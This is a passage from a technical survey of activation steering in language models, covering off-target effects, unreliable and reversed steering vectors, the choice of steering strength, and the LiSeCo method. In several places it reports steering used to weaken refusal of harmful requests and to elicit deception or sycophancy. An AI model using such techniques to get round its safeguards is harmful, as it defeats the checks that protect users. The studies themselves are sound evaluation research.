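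Adding a prompt to steering helps only if α is lowered. At the same α, the combination damaged summaries more than steering alone, especially when α was above 1 or below −1. This may also explain why adding a prompt did not rescue Auto Steer in the tests by Sprejer and colleagues, where the tool set the steering strength.

Another approach is to build a less harmful vector. Xu and colleagues train theirs, with a method called SPLIT, to minimise

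λ₊L₊ + λ₋L₋ + γ · max(0, θ − (L₋ − L₊))

L₊ and L₋ are the negative log-probabilities of the positive and negative answers. The first two terms keep both answers likely, which preserves utility. The last term favors the positive answer until the gap between L₊ and L₋ reaches θ. The other symbols are fixed weights.

AxBench is a benchmark for steering towards concepts. The results on it combine scores for the concept, instruction-following and fluency into one number out of 2. SPLIT scored 1.65 on both Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B, a small improvement over the next best trained vectors, which scored 1.56 on Gemma and 1.64 on Qwen. Mean-difference vectors scored only 1.06 and 1.00.

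Herbster and colleagues tried to limit the damage by changing a token's activation only when it falls on the wrong side of a probe's boundary. One version of the method moves the activation to a fixed target position, and the other reflects it across the boundary, sometimes moving it further than a plain reflection would. The researchers gave Llama 3.3 70B system prompts that told it to be dishonest or dismissive, then steered it towards honesty or compassion. A judge model scored the responses from 0 to 100.

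| Target and method | Target score | Coherence | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty, no steering | 24 | 94 | 82% |
| Honesty, fixed α | 75 | 89 | About 69% |
| Honesty, fixed target position | 77 | 87 | 66% |
| Honesty, reflection | 62 | 89 | 79% |
| Compassion, no steering | 25 | 88 | 82% |
| Compassion, fixed α | 78 | 87 | About 75% |
| Compassion, fixed target position | 75 | 91 | 78% |
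| Compassion, reflection | 71 | 95 | 82% |

All the coherence scores are high partly because the researchers selected settings that kept at least 90% of the coherence obtained with a benign prompt. The methods differ more clearly on MMLU. Reflection preserved the most knowledge but restored the least honesty and compassion. When the target was honesty, moving activations to a fixed position reduced accuracy even more than using a fixed α. On this model, many tokens in ordinary questions fell on the dishonest side of the boundary, so the method altered activations that needed no correction.

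The selective methods were less sensitive to the setting. At higher values, fixed steering towards compassion reduced MMLU accuracy to below 25%, while reflection preserved it across the tested range. In ten-turn conversations about emotional problems, coherence declined with a fixed α but not with either selective method.

On a second model, Qwen3.6 27B, the advantage held for compassion but not for honesty. For compassion, the selective methods scored 77 and 78, compared with 71 for a fixed α, with equal coherence. For honesty, they scored 66 and 54, compared with 80 for the fixed α, with almost equal coherence.

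## Unintended changes in other behaviours

A control can change a text in unintended ways without making it less fluent or accurate. A reply steered towards brevity may be correct and well written, yet sound less expert. The usual tests for general damage (perplexity, repetition counts and knowledge questions) do not detect this kind of off-target effect. Detecting it requires both a separate readout for each behaviour of interest and a range of α in which the text stays intact, because broken text scores differently on almost everything.

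### Early evidence from social bias

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) was an early attempt to measure such effects. The researchers took 29 sparse-autoencoder features related to social bias and politics from Claude 3 Sonnet and tried α values from −20 to 20. For all 29 features, accuracy on academic questions held up fairly well between −5 and 5 and dropped sharply outside that range. They then looked for changes in bias between −5 and 5.

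One feature was active in texts that discuss gender bias. Raising α from −5 to 5 increased the model's gender-bias score by 10% and its age-bias score by 13%, although the feature had no obvious link to age. A feature for anti-abortion views raised the share of anti-immigration answers by about 22%, while the feature for immigration changed it by only 4%. A feature's label therefore does not reliably predict its effect on the output.

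Some of the broad effects were welcome: two features, for neutrality and for considering multiple perspectives, tended to lower bias scores in all nine categories of the test. The estimates are noisy because they rest on ten sampled answers per question. The study also covered only 29 features out of millions, and only a few behaviours.

### A matrix of 67 behaviours

In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) measured off-target effects on a much larger scale. They listed 67 behaviours of a chat assistant, such as showing empathy, giving examples, asking clarifying questions and detecting harmful intent. For each behaviour, they built a difference-of-means vector from about 50 pairs of prompts and checked whether it reliably changed that behaviour. The vectors did so for 52 behaviours on Gemma 3 4B, 52 on Gemma 3 12B and 47 on Qwen 2.5 7B. They kept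 the remaining behaviours in the study to check for off-target effects on them.

In this set-up, α is the length of the push as a share of the typical activation length. For each vector, the researchers looked for the widest range of α in which every sampled text passed two checks. Its perplexity under the unsteered model could be at most 20% higher than normal, and it could not be too repetitive. The limits were between 0.008 and 0.06 on Gemma 3 4B but between 0.3 and 0.8 on Qwen, so even a relative α is hard to compare across models. (Three vectors on Gemma 3 4B ran at 2.5 times the limit that a later test found, but they account for only 3% of that model's total off-target effect.)

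The models then answered 96 prompts at five evenly spaced values of α, four times each. The prompts included vague requests, coding problems, angry complaints and borderline-harmful questions, because a behaviour such as refusal can only change where there is an occasion for it. Another model, Gemma 4 31B, scored every answer on all 67 behaviours, nearly always on a scale from 1 to 4. For each prompt, Ong and colleagues fitted a straight line to the scores of each behaviour as α rose. They averaged the slopes over the prompts and multiplied the result by the width of the range:

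Δᵢⱼ = wᵢ · Mᵢⱼ

Here Mᵢⱼ is the average slope for behaviour j when the program steers behaviour i, and wᵢ is the width of the range for vector i. Suppose a brevity vector gives average expertise scores of 3.2, 3.1, 3.0, 2.8 and 2.7 as α goes from −0.04 to 0.04. The slope is −6.5 and the width is 0.08, so Δ is −0.52 points.

These values fill a cross-effect matrix, with a row for each steered behaviour and a column for each measured one. Depending on the model, 33% to 50% of the tested pairs showed a statistically significant effect, or 22 to 33 off-target effects per vector. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points, but a few were far larger. When Gemma 3 4B was steered to explain its policies clearly, its initiative (its tendency to volunteer suggestions) rose by 1.09 points. The smallest effect the study could typically detect was about 0.1 points, so the pairs without a significant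 effect may still have small ones.

Random vectors changed the scores by only about 0.007 points, even at 7.5 times the usual strength. This suggests the effects depend on the specific directions, though the control covered six combinations with one random seed. The evidence that the judge measures the right thing is mixed. Its scores had a rank correlation of 0.93 with those of a second judge from a different model family, on the answers both scored. One of the researchers also rated 15 behaviours without seeing the judge's scores, starting from ratings that a language model had drafted. These ratings reached the preset standard of a 0.70 correlation with the judge's scores on only four behaviours, including empathy and the use of analogies. The effects are therefore consistent between model judges, but human readers might not recognise all of them.

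### Elaborate and terse answers

A single pattern accounts for about 64% of the variance in the matrix on all three models. It ranges from terse answers to elaborate ones with more initiative, examples and step-by-step teaching. A vector for one of these elaborate behaviours tends to shift the others in the same direction.

The pattern remained just as dominant after Ong and colleagues removed the estimated effect of length from the scores, so it isn't explained by the judge giving longer answers higher scores on many behaviours. Overlap between the behaviours' definitions doesn't explain it either, because in unsteered text the strongest pattern accounts for only 9% to 10% of the variance in the scores.

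A developer could catch many of the largest off-target effects by checking whether answers have become more or less elaborate. But this check would miss many others, because roughly half of the significant effects come mainly from something other than a change in elaborateness. These include most of the effect on safety-related behaviours in the two Gemma models.

### Why similar vectors are a poor guide

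Researchers often estimate the risk of an off-target effect from the cosine similarity between two steering vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. This value is the same whichever behaviour is steered, but the matrix shows that the effects can differ. Among pairs in which each behaviour significantly affects the other, 18% to 26% have effects with opposite signs. On Gemma 3 4B, for example, steering towards thoroughness makes the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering it to disclose uncertainty makes it less thorough. These signs were stable. When Ong and colleagues repeatedly split the prompts into random halves, both signs held in both halves for at least 95% of the opposite-signed pairs.

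If steering behaviour A increases B but steering B decreases A, a symmetric similarity measure cannot predict both effects. The similarity of A to B equals the similarity of B to A, so the measure gives the same prediction for both.

The asymmetry can arise even when activations have only two components. Suppose steering behaviour A adds v_A = (1, 0) to the activation and steering behaviour B adds v_B = (0, 1). The amount of A in the output is the dot product of the activation with r_A = (1, −0.5), and the amount of B is the dot product with r_B = (0.5, 1). Each vector raises its own behaviour by 1, but steering A also raises B by 0.5 (r_B·v_A = 0.5), while steering B lowers A by 0.5 (r_A·v_B = −0.5). The two steering vectors are at right angles, so someone who checked only their cosine similarity, which is 0, would expect no interaction.

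In the real models, cosine similarity explained at most 19% of the variation in effects on behaviours left out of the fit, and the best of several variants explained 23%. Similarity to the refusal vector did not correlate positively with the measured change in refusal. Low similarity to a safety-related vector is therefore no evidence that a control does not affect safety.

Asymmetry only partly explains these poor results. A symmetric measure can still get one of the two signs right in every opposite-signed pair, so even if 26% of pairs have opposite signs, it could in principle predict 87% of the signs correctly.

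### Forecasting the effects before steering

Ong and colleagues' own forecast treats the two behaviours differently, as the example does. It represents the steered behaviour by its steering vector vᵢ and the measured behaviour by a linear probe rⱼ, which estimates the judge's score from activations four or five layers later. A matrix W, which the researchers fitted by regression, predicts the later activations from the earlier ones. The forecast is

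M̂ᵢⱼ = rⱼ · (Wvᵢ)

Wvᵢ estimates the change that adding the steering vector vᵢ will cause at the later layer, and the dot product with the probe estimates how much that change will move the score. Swapping the two behaviours changes both the vector and the probe, so the two forecasts can have opposite signs. Fitting W and the probes takes 1,288 to 2,039 ordinary answers per model, compared with about 128,000 steered answers for the full matrix. The method also works for behaviours that have no effective steering vector.

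To test the forecast, the researchers left out one behaviour at a time and checked the tenth of predictions with the largest predicted effects. The forecast gave the correct sign for 68% to 78% of these, depending on the model, while always guessing the more common sign was right for 50% to 58%. Plain cosine similarity was right for 66% to 75% of its own top tenth, and its difference from the forecast was too small to distinguish from chance. The forecast had a clearer advantage in ranking the effects, with a rank correlation with the measured effects of 0.27 to 0.39, compared with 0.14 to 0.28 for cosine similarity.

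The forecast is weaker at predicting the size of effects, which depends mostly on which behaviour is measured. Some behaviours shift easily whichever vector is used, and a list of these behaviours from earlier steering experiments is a more reliable guide to the largest effects. The top tenth of the forecast's predictions contained only about a fifth of the large effects. A developer can use the forecast to decide what to test first, but would miss most of the large changes by testing only the behaviours it flags.

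### Effects on safety-related behaviour

In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026) measured off-target effects with established benchmarks instead of a list of behaviours. They applied five steering methods to Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B to reduce hallucination, reduce social bias and, as a test of robustness, weaken the refusal of harmful requests. They then tested the steered models on 18 datasets covering these areas as well as reasoning, honesty, moral and political judgement, and social behaviours such as sycophancy.

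Their measure of off-target change, called entanglement, is

entanglement = √(average of (steered score − unsteered score)²)

over the datasets outside the target area. Squaring stops gains and losses from cancelling out. If four scores change by +0.10, −0.10, 0 and 0, the average change is zero but the entanglement is 0.07. The measure doesn't distinguish improvements from harm, so a reader still has to look at the individual scores.

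Siu and colleagues found that steering changed social behaviours and moral and political judgement most, by more than 10 percentage points on Llama and about 5 on the other two models. Reasoning changed by less than 2 points. This does not necessarily contradict the large losses that Sprejer and colleagues measured with Auto Steer, because Siu and colleagues discarded any setting that altered the model's predictions on ordinary instructions too much. Without that filter, entanglement (unintended change in other behaviours) often more than doubled.

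Steering for the same purpose could also have opposite side effects on different models. Steering against hallucination made Gemma agree more often with left-leaning political statements (a shift of up to 28%) and Llama with right-leaning ones (up to 25%). Testing one model therefore does little to predict the side effects on another.

Two of the five methods remove a direction from the activations and have no adjustable α, and the benchmark includes results for the other three at only one selected setting. It therefore doesn't show how entanglement grows with α, but *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) reports that target effects and side effects generally increase together. Steering only on prompts that resemble the intended ones reduced entanglement in most cases but did not remove it.

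Siu and colleagues suggest superposition as a possible cause but did not test it. Superposition is the idea that a model represents more concepts in its activations than there are dimensions, so that their directions overlap. Overlap between the steering vectors is symmetric, so it could not by itself explain the opposite-signed pairs in Ong and colleagues' matrix, but overlap between steering vectors and the directions that later layers read could explain them.

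### Controlling two properties at once

A natural remedy for a control's known off-target effect is to add a second control that counteracts it. Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) tried this with sycophancy and warmth in *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*. A chatbot that supports people in distress should be warm without agreeing to everything, but the steering vectors for the two traits point in similar directions.

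| Steering | Sycophancy | Warmth |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0% | 61.5% |
| Sycophancy at α = −1 | 46.0% | 26.5% |
| Warmth at α = +1 | 84.5% | 66.0% |
| Both, added together | 51.5% | 30.0% |
| Both, with separated coordinates | 51.5% | 42.0–43.0% |

Lowering sycophancy removed more than half of the warmth, and the warmth vector restored very little of it. The researchers' remedy, shown in the last row, gives each trait its own coordinate, so that changing one coordinate leaves the other fixed. This recovered part of the lost warmth, but the model remained much less warm than before steering.

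The reason for the improvement is not entirely clear. Adding a fixed amount to one of the new coordinates and converting back is algebraically the same as adding the original steering vector. The change of coordinates can matter when the program sets a trait to a chosen level, because the program measures the starting level differently. The version that sets levels scored 43.0%, but the additive version scored 42.0%, so some of the gain probably comes from a difference in the amounts added.

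*Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) found cosine similarities of up to 0.68 between vectors for personality traits. Forcing the vectors to be at right angles made steering substantially weaker, which suggests that the part they share contributes to the steering effect.

Interference also occurs when people control a model only by prompting. In *Funny or Persuasive, but Not Both*, Labroo, Sheth and colleagues (2026) asked models to express a property at five levels, from 0 to 4, first alone and then together with a second property. They paired properties that people can easily tell apart, such as humour and persuasiveness.

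For each prompt, the model wrote five texts, one per level. GPT-4.1 compared every pair of texts and chose the one with more of the property, or declared a tie. It judged each pair in both orders, because judges can favour whichever text comes first. The researchers ranked the five texts by their total scores and calculated the Spearman correlation with the requested order. Swapping two neighbouring texts lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.9. If the text that should be the least funny ranks as the second funniest and the rest stay in order, the correlation is 0.4.

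The table shows correlations averaged over 75 story prompts. In the "fixed" condition, all five texts had the same requested level of the second property, while in the "random" condition that level varied from text to text.

| Model | Property (second property) | Alone | Second fixed | Second random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 11B | Humour (persuasiveness) | 0.81 | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Humour (persuasiveness) | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
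| Qwen3 14B | Humour (persuasiveness) | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Clarity (politeness) | 0.92 | 0.35 | 0.29 |

Llama lost most of its control over humour even when the requested persuasiveness stayed the same, while Qwen lost almost none. Gemma kept most of its control over humour but not over clarity, so the loss depends on both the property and the model. Some of the loss may occur because following two numerical requests is harder than following one, whatever they concern. The correlation measures only the order of the texts, so a model could score 1 while making every text far too funny.

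Even asking a model for one property can change others. In *A Concise Agent is Less Expert*, Cho, Yuan and colleagues (2026) asked three models to reply in one of twelve styles, such as concise, friendly or polite, and had a judge model compare each reply with one written without a style request. The judge rated the concise replies as more expert than the neutral ones in only 25.6% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no difference. In preliminary tests, Anthropic had also found that prompting had off-target effects comparable to those of feature steering.

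Cho and colleagues then tried to restore the lost expertise on Llama 3 8B. When the prompt asked only for concision, the replies won 81% of comparisons on concision and 28% on expertise. Asking for both raised expertise to 71% but cut concision to 48%, so the replies were no more concise than neutral ones. Keeping the concise prompt and adding a steering vector for expertise gave 66% and 37%. Other pairs were easier to combine. Asking Llama to be curious had made it less empathetic, and asking for both qualities raised its win rate on empathy from 44% to 88% and on curiosity from 82% to 93%.

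## Prompts and targets that respond weakly or in reverse

Averages, such as those Panickssery and colleagues reported for CAA, can hide prompts that respond weakly or in reverse. In 2024, Tan and colleagues published what they describe as the first analysis of this variation between prompts.

### Slopes for individual prompts

Tan and colleagues used 40 sets of multiple-choice questions, most of which test a chat model for a personality trait or an opinion. They built a CAA vector from 40% of the questions in each set, chose the layer with another 10%, and tested on the remaining half. They steered Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat at seven values of α from −1.5 to 1.5. For each question, they fitted a line across these values to the logit of the target answer minus the logit of the other answer, and took its slope.

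The slopes varied widely within every dataset. Most of them clustered around one value in a dataset on corrigibility, while they formed two clusters in a dataset on myopia. In some datasets one of the clusters was negative, and in several datasets steering had the opposite of the intended effect on almost half of the questions.

Part of the variation came from the answer format. The target answer could be option A or option B, and in many datasets it could also be "Yes" or "No". Tan and colleagues balanced these labels in the training data, but the slopes on the test questions still depended on them. The models were generally easier to steer towards "Yes" than towards "No", but whether A or B was easier differed between datasets.

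Suppose one unit of α adds 1 to the logit difference in favour of the target answer and also adds 1.5 in favour of "Yes". The slope is then 2.5 when the target is "Yes" and −0.5 when it is "No". If the questions are split evenly between the two, the average slope is 1, even though the control works in reverse on half of them. Correcting for the model's general tendency to answer "Yes" would not help, because that shifts the intercept and not the slope.

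The labels explained a large share of the variance in some datasets and little in others. The datasets ranked similarly by average slope on the two models (rank correlation 0.77), so Tan and colleagues concluded that steerability is mostly a property of the dataset. But both models answered the same questions in the same format, so the correlation could come from the behaviour, the way the questions test it, or both.

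### What predicts a reliable vector

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, looked for the cause of weak and reversed responses in the activations used to build the vector. They tested 36 multiple-choice datasets on Llama 2 7B Chat, with 250 training pairs and 500 test prompts each. They counted a prompt as reversed if its logit difference was lower at α = 1 than without steering. About a third of all prompts were reversed, with rates from 3% to 50% across datasets. A vector unrelated to the target might be expected to reverse about 50%.

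Two properties of the training activations predicted reliability. One is agreement, the average cosine similarity between each pair's own difference and the final vector v. The other is how well v separates the positive and negative examples:

d′ = |m₊ − m₋| / √((s₊² + s₋²)/2)

Here m₊ and m₋ are the average positions of the two classes along v, and s₊ and s₋ are their standard deviations. Suppose the averages are 2 apart and both classes are normally distributed. If both standard deviations are 0.5, d′ is 4 and about 2% of each class lies on the wrong side of the midpoint between the averages. If both are 2, d′ falls to 1 and that share rises to about 31%. Datasets with higher agreement or a higher d′ had larger average effects and fewer reversed prompts.

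Part of the link with effect size comes from the length of v. Differences that point in different directions partly cancel out, which shortens v, so the same α gives a weaker push, though this can't explain reversed effects. In his thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun found that individual differences were typically about twice as long as v in the most steerable datasets, but more than four times as long in the least steerable.

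Newer models show a similar pattern. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (Bhattarai and Alhanai, 2026) divides the squared length of v by the total variance within the two classes. Across 38 multiple-choice datasets and many layers, this ratio correlated with the average slope in each of six Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models, with coefficients between 0.69 and 0.82.

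They then generated artificial activations with a known true direction for the concept. The ratio closely tracked how well v matched that direction, with a rank correlation of 0.91, and had almost no relation to how much the concepts' directions overlapped. This suggests that steering works when averaging recovers the right direction. However, the artificial concept was built to have a single true direction, so the test cannot show that real concepts have one.

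### Traits, roles and public figures

Some targets are harder to steer than others. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, another version of the study *What Can We Actually Steer?*, tested 50 behaviours in five categories on Llama 3.1 8B. They built each vector from 200 examples and added it at layer 15. For comparison, they described the desired persona in a prompt. GPT-4.1 scored the answers from 0 to 100 for how strongly they expressed the behaviour:

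| Category | Examples | Steered | Prompted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | Extraversion, neuroticism | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misalignment | Deception, sycophancy | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Persona archetypes | Pirate, vegan advocate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures | Marie Curie, Albert Einstein | 51.4 | 89.1 |

In the fifth category, style and format, steering could produce double spacing, but it often did worse than prompting at producing capital letters.

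Bas and Novak propose that a vector can shift a general disposition but cannot supply knowledge, such as the facts of Curie's life. The same model played these roles well when prompted, so it had the knowledge, but the vector did not elicit it. They acknowledge that another layer might have worked better.

The steered text was also much less coherent and relevant than the prompted text. Averaged over all behaviours, coherence was 49.3 with steering and about 88 with prompting. Relevance to the question was 44.0 with steering, compared with 78.6 for prompted Llama and 82.4 for prompted GPT-4. The high scores for personality traits therefore do not mean that steering was as useful as prompting. Steering also scored more than 60 points higher than prompting on hallucination, but Hundia and colleagues noticed that judges can mistake broken text for hallucination.

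Bas and Novak found no relation between the separation of the training examples and the steered score (r = −0.045). This seems to contradict Braun and colleagues, but the two studies measured different things. Bas and Novak used the raw gap between positive and negative examples rather than d′, which divides that gap by the spread. A gap of 10 with standard deviations of 20 gives a d′ of only 0.5, while a gap of 2 with standard deviations of 0.5 gives a d′ of 4. They also scored the final free text, while Braun and colleagues measured the change in an answer's logits. A high d′ may predict that change without predicting how well the model writes in character.

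### From a broad tone to an exact word

The same behaviour can be easy or hard to control depending on how specific the request is. In *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) defined targets at three levels of detail. For sentiment, the broadest target might be to express enthusiasm, the next to express it through celebratory emphasis, and the most specific to use the word "hooray".

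They tested eight targets at each level for sentiment, and the same number for personality and for language features such as redundancy. They chose α on separate validation questions. GPT-4.1 mini rated each answer from 0 to 4 for the target, for following the instruction and for fluency, and the researchers combined the ratings with a harmonic mean, which is low if any of the three is low. These are the combined sentiment scores for Gemma 2 9B:

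| Method | Broad tone | Manner of expression | Exact wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 1.61 | 1.40 | 0.00 |
| Mean-difference vector | 2.92 | 2.68 | 0.08 |
| Trained vector (RePS) | 3.21 | 2.53 | 1.64 |
| Prompt with three examples | 3.35 | 3.24 | 2.71 |

Steering nearly matched prompting on broad tone but did much worse on exact wording. The pattern was the same in the other two models. On exact wording, the mean-difference vector scored 0.01 on Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.00 on Llama 3.1 8B, while the trained vector scored 1.11 on Qwen and 0.78 on Llama.

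Many ordinary answers are already somewhat enthusiastic, so the unsteered model scores 1.61 for broad tone, but almost none contain the required word. Even so, the mean-difference vector added 1.31 points at the broad level and only 0.08 at the most specific level.

Xu and colleagues found that after raising α, the required wording was often still missing even when the stronger steering had damaged the rest of the answer. One likely reason is that a word such as "hooray" needs to appear once, in a suitable place, while a fixed vector gives the same push at every token. But the trained vector is also fixed and did much better, so at least part of the failure comes from how the researchers obtained the direction.

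### Testing the explanations

Too little data is unlikely to explain a poor estimate of the direction for the multiple-choice datasets in Braun's thesis. In most of them, a vector built from 150 pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with one built from 500. More data of the same kind would therefore hardly change the vector, although it could still be a poor estimate.

In *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) argue that a small part of the vector v causes most of the harm. They looked for "sharp" directions, along which a small change to v bends the model's response most strongly, and removed the part of v along the 15 sharpest. That part made up only 1% to 5% of v's squared length.

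Such a small part can matter if the model is very sensitive to it. For example, a vector of length 1 with 5% of its squared length in a harmful direction has a harmful part of length 0.22 and a remainder of length 0.97. If the target's log-odds fall by 5 per unit of the harmful part and rise by 1 per unit of the remainder, adding the vector changes them by about −0.14. Flipping the sign of the whole vector gives only +0.14, while removing the harmful part gives +0.97.

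In free text, the cleaned vectors did better than the original CAA vectors in all 25 conditions that Azizi and colleagues tested. At one layer of Mistral 7B, the positive sentiment score rose from 0.67 to 0.97. The original sycophancy vectors were meant to make the models more honest but often made them less honest. Cleaning these vectors reduced the loss of honesty, and worked better than flipping their sign in 8 of 10 conditions.

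Their evidence that sharp directions themselves reverse behaviour is weaker. Steering along the sharp part alone gave "anti-steer" rates of 53% to 100%, but this rate counts every prompt on which the unwanted token is more likely than the wanted one after steering, even if it was already more likely before. Random directions scored 60% to 86% in most conditions, so many of the rates for sharp directions are no higher than those for random ones.

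Braun's thesis favours a different explanation, which is that some behaviours do not correspond to a single direction. Disagreement among the training differences fits this view, but an experiment with seven kinds of training prompt complicates it. Some of the prompts included instructions or worked examples to bring out the behaviour more clearly. Vectors built from different kinds of prompt for the same behaviour had cosine similarities as low as 0.07, yet they steered about equally well, with 29% to 43% of test prompts moving in the opposite direction to the one intended.

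Adding instructions or examples also made the training differences agree more, without making steering more reliable. Agreement can therefore predict which behaviours are steerable without being the cause, as Braun also cautions. (All the vectors faced the same test format, which may have favoured those trained on similar prompts.)

Braun also found that a linear classifier could separate the positive and negative activations even in datasets where they overlapped along v. This is weak evidence that the model uses a better direction than v, because he measured the separation on the same 1,000 activations that he used to fit the classifier. Each activation has 4,096 numbers, and with more dimensions than examples, a linear boundary can separate almost any set of labels.

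Steering can also fail because it is applied at the wrong layer. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* tested Gemma 2 2B on sequences such as the days of the week. From layer 5, a small neural network recovered the correct next item in 91% of cases, but applying the unembedding matrix directly recovered nothing before layer 18. The paper also reports that steering had no measurable effect at layer 13 but worked at layer 24. Failure at one layer is therefore weak evidence that a concept lacks a usable direction.

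When a prompt already makes an output nearly certain or nearly impossible, steering can change the output's log-odds while barely changing its probability. This can explain a weak response measured in probabilities. Tan and colleagues and Braun and colleagues measured differences in logits, which don't flatten in this way, so this effect cannot explain the reversals they found.

The prompt may still change the slope. Tan and colleagues added instructions that encouraged or discouraged the target, and found that vectors transferred somewhat less well between settings where the unsteered model behaved differently. The correlations were weak (−0.26 for Llama and −0.46 for Qwen), but they are a concern because people often steer a model towards behaviour it does not normally show.

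Finally, the problem may be the readout, as with the answer labels. Gao and colleagues, for example, found that a sycophancy vector had opposite effects on multiple-choice answers and free text. Some prompts that look reversed may therefore respond correctly when the model writes its own answer.

Current evidence partly supports each explanation. Answer labels account for many reversals in some datasets. Poorly estimated steering vectors account for some weak responses, since trained vectors can succeed where mean differences fail. However, those comparisons report averages rather than the share of prompts that moved the wrong way.

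One experiment could separate the causes more cleanly. A researcher would take a dataset with many reversed prompts and measure each prompt's log-odds with the answer labels both ways round, along with a score for free text. Using half of the prompts, the researcher would train one vector by gradient descent, then a separate vector for each group of prompts with similar unsteered activations. All the vectors would have the same length as the original mean-difference vector and act at the same layer. The other half of the prompts would provide the test:

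| Result on the test prompts | Most likely cause |
|---|---|
| The reversal follows the answer label, or disappears in free text | The readout |
| The log-odds moves as intended but the probability barely changes | The prompt already settles the matter |
| One trained vector moves nearly all prompts the right way | The mean difference was a poor estimate |
| Only the separate vectors move them the right way | The concept is not one direction |

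If none of the vectors worked, the researcher would have to repeat the test at other layers before concluding that adding a vector cannot steer the model towards the target.

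## Adjusting the control value to the prompt and the text as it is written

Most studies use one α for all prompts, although prompts respond differently to the same α. Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest first finding the largest value before the output clearly degenerates, for example because nearly all the probability falls on a few tokens or the prompt no longer affects the output. They then suggest searching below that value for the one that produces the target most often within a set limit on quality loss, such as a maximum rise in cross-entropy.

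*Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) starts α at 15 for each validation sample, lowers it by one until the output stops repeating itself, and averages the final values. This average is too high for some samples. For example, if repetition stops at 6, 10 and 14 for three samples, the average of 10 is above the first sample's limit.

*How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) tested the second step with a limit on lost accuracy. Raj steered four chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters towards and away from seven behaviours, using CAA vectors and nine α values from −2 to 2. A value was acceptable only if the lower confidence bound for the change in accuracy was no more than 1, 3 or 5 percentage points below zero on each of three benchmarks. Raj then took the acceptable value with the largest effect on the behaviour, or zero if no other value qualified, and tested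 it on new data.

The behavioural effects were similar on the new data, with a rank correlation of 0.945. Staying within the budget was harder. With a budget of 1 point, only 37.5% of the nonzero settings still had a reliable effect and an acceptable loss, compared with 72.7% at 3 points and 76.8% at 5. Sampling noise may explain some of the failures at 1 point. If steering corrects 75 of 1,500 answers and spoils another 75, accuracy doesn't change, but the lower confidence bound on the change is still more than a point below zero. Raj also found that settings within the budget could harm abilities that the three benchmarks didn't cover.

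*Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) measures the target effect as the difference between the result and the average result of ten random vectors at the same α. It selects the α at which this difference is largest in the intended direction.

Even a carefully chosen α is a compromise, because prompts require different amounts of steering. Suppose one unit of α adds 2 to the log-odds of positive text, and a user wants a probability of 0.8, or log-odds of 1.39. A prompt that starts at −4 requires an α of 2.69, one that starts at 0 requires 0.69, and one that starts at 3 requires no steering. Using 2.69 throughout gives the second prompt almost four times the required α. If the damage grows with α², as it does for small values in the theory, the damage for that prompt is about 15 times as large as necessary. The required α can also change during generation, since a cheerful opening makes a cheerful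 continuation more likely.

### LiSeCo

In LiSeCo, the user sets a threshold p instead of α, and the program makes the smallest change that lowers a probe's estimate of unwanted text to p. Cheng, Baroni and Amo Alonso (2024) derive the formula for this change in *Linearly Controlled Language Generation with Performative Guarantees* and test it on toxicity.

Each layer has its own linear probe. If x is the activation and w is the probe's weights for allowed text minus its weights for toxic text, the estimated probability of toxicity is

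P(toxic) = 1 / (1 + exp(w·x))

This is at most p when w·x is at least ln(1/p − 1). Moving at right angles to w would not change w·x, so the shortest move to the threshold is along w:

x̃ = x + αw

α = (ln(1/p − 1) − w·x) / ‖w‖² if P(toxic) > p, and 0 otherwise

Suppose p = 0.1, w·x = −1 and w has length 2. The probe's estimate is 0.73. Since ln 9 is 2.20, α is (2.20 + 1)/4 = 0.80. Adding 0.80w raises w·x to 2.20 and lowers the estimate to 0.1. If w·x had been 3, the estimate would have been 0.05, so the program would have changed nothing. With p = 0.01, α for the first activation would be 1.40.

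A change at one layer alters the input to the next, so the smallest total change depends on all the layers together and has no simple solution. LiSeCo therefore solves each layer separately, and the total change may be larger than necessary. Cheng and colleagues also solve the reverse problem of finding the push of a given length that lowers the probe's estimate most. The answer is a push along w, which is ordinary steering with a fixed α.

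The probes for the toxicity experiment were trained on online comments that people had labelled as toxic or not, and their average accuracy on held-out comments was between 86% and 90%. Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Pythia 6.9B then continued 300 prompts from web text, and a separate classifier judged the continuations. The main comparison used only prompts to which the unsteered model had given a toxic continuation, 25 for Llama and 37 each for Mistral and Pythia.

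Lower thresholds led to fewer toxic continuations. At p = 0.01, LiSeCo did about as well on Llama as instruction tuning. Generation with LiSeCo took 8% to 17% longer per token than unsteered generation.

The researchers also rated the naturalness of the texts from 1 to 5, without knowing which method had produced each one. LiSeCo's ratings generally stayed high but tended to fall as p was lowered, most clearly on Mistral. In one published example, Mistral's text was readable at p = 0.3 but became rows of quotation marks at 0.1. ActAdd received low ratings because it produced repeated words at every setting they tried. The ratings are limited evidence of quality because the researchers did the rating and published the results only as a plot.

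LiSeCo kept the probe scores below p, as the formula guarantees. However, the push acts along the direction the probe measures, so the score falls even if that direction has no effect on the text. If the probes were accurate on generated text, the share of toxic continuations should have stayed below p, but this happened only on Mistral. The rank correlation between the probe scores and the separate classifier's scores was 0.38 on Mistral, 0.20 on Llama and 0.06 on Pythia, where it was not statistically significant. The probes' high accuracy on human comments did not carry over to the models' own text.

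### Feedback controllers

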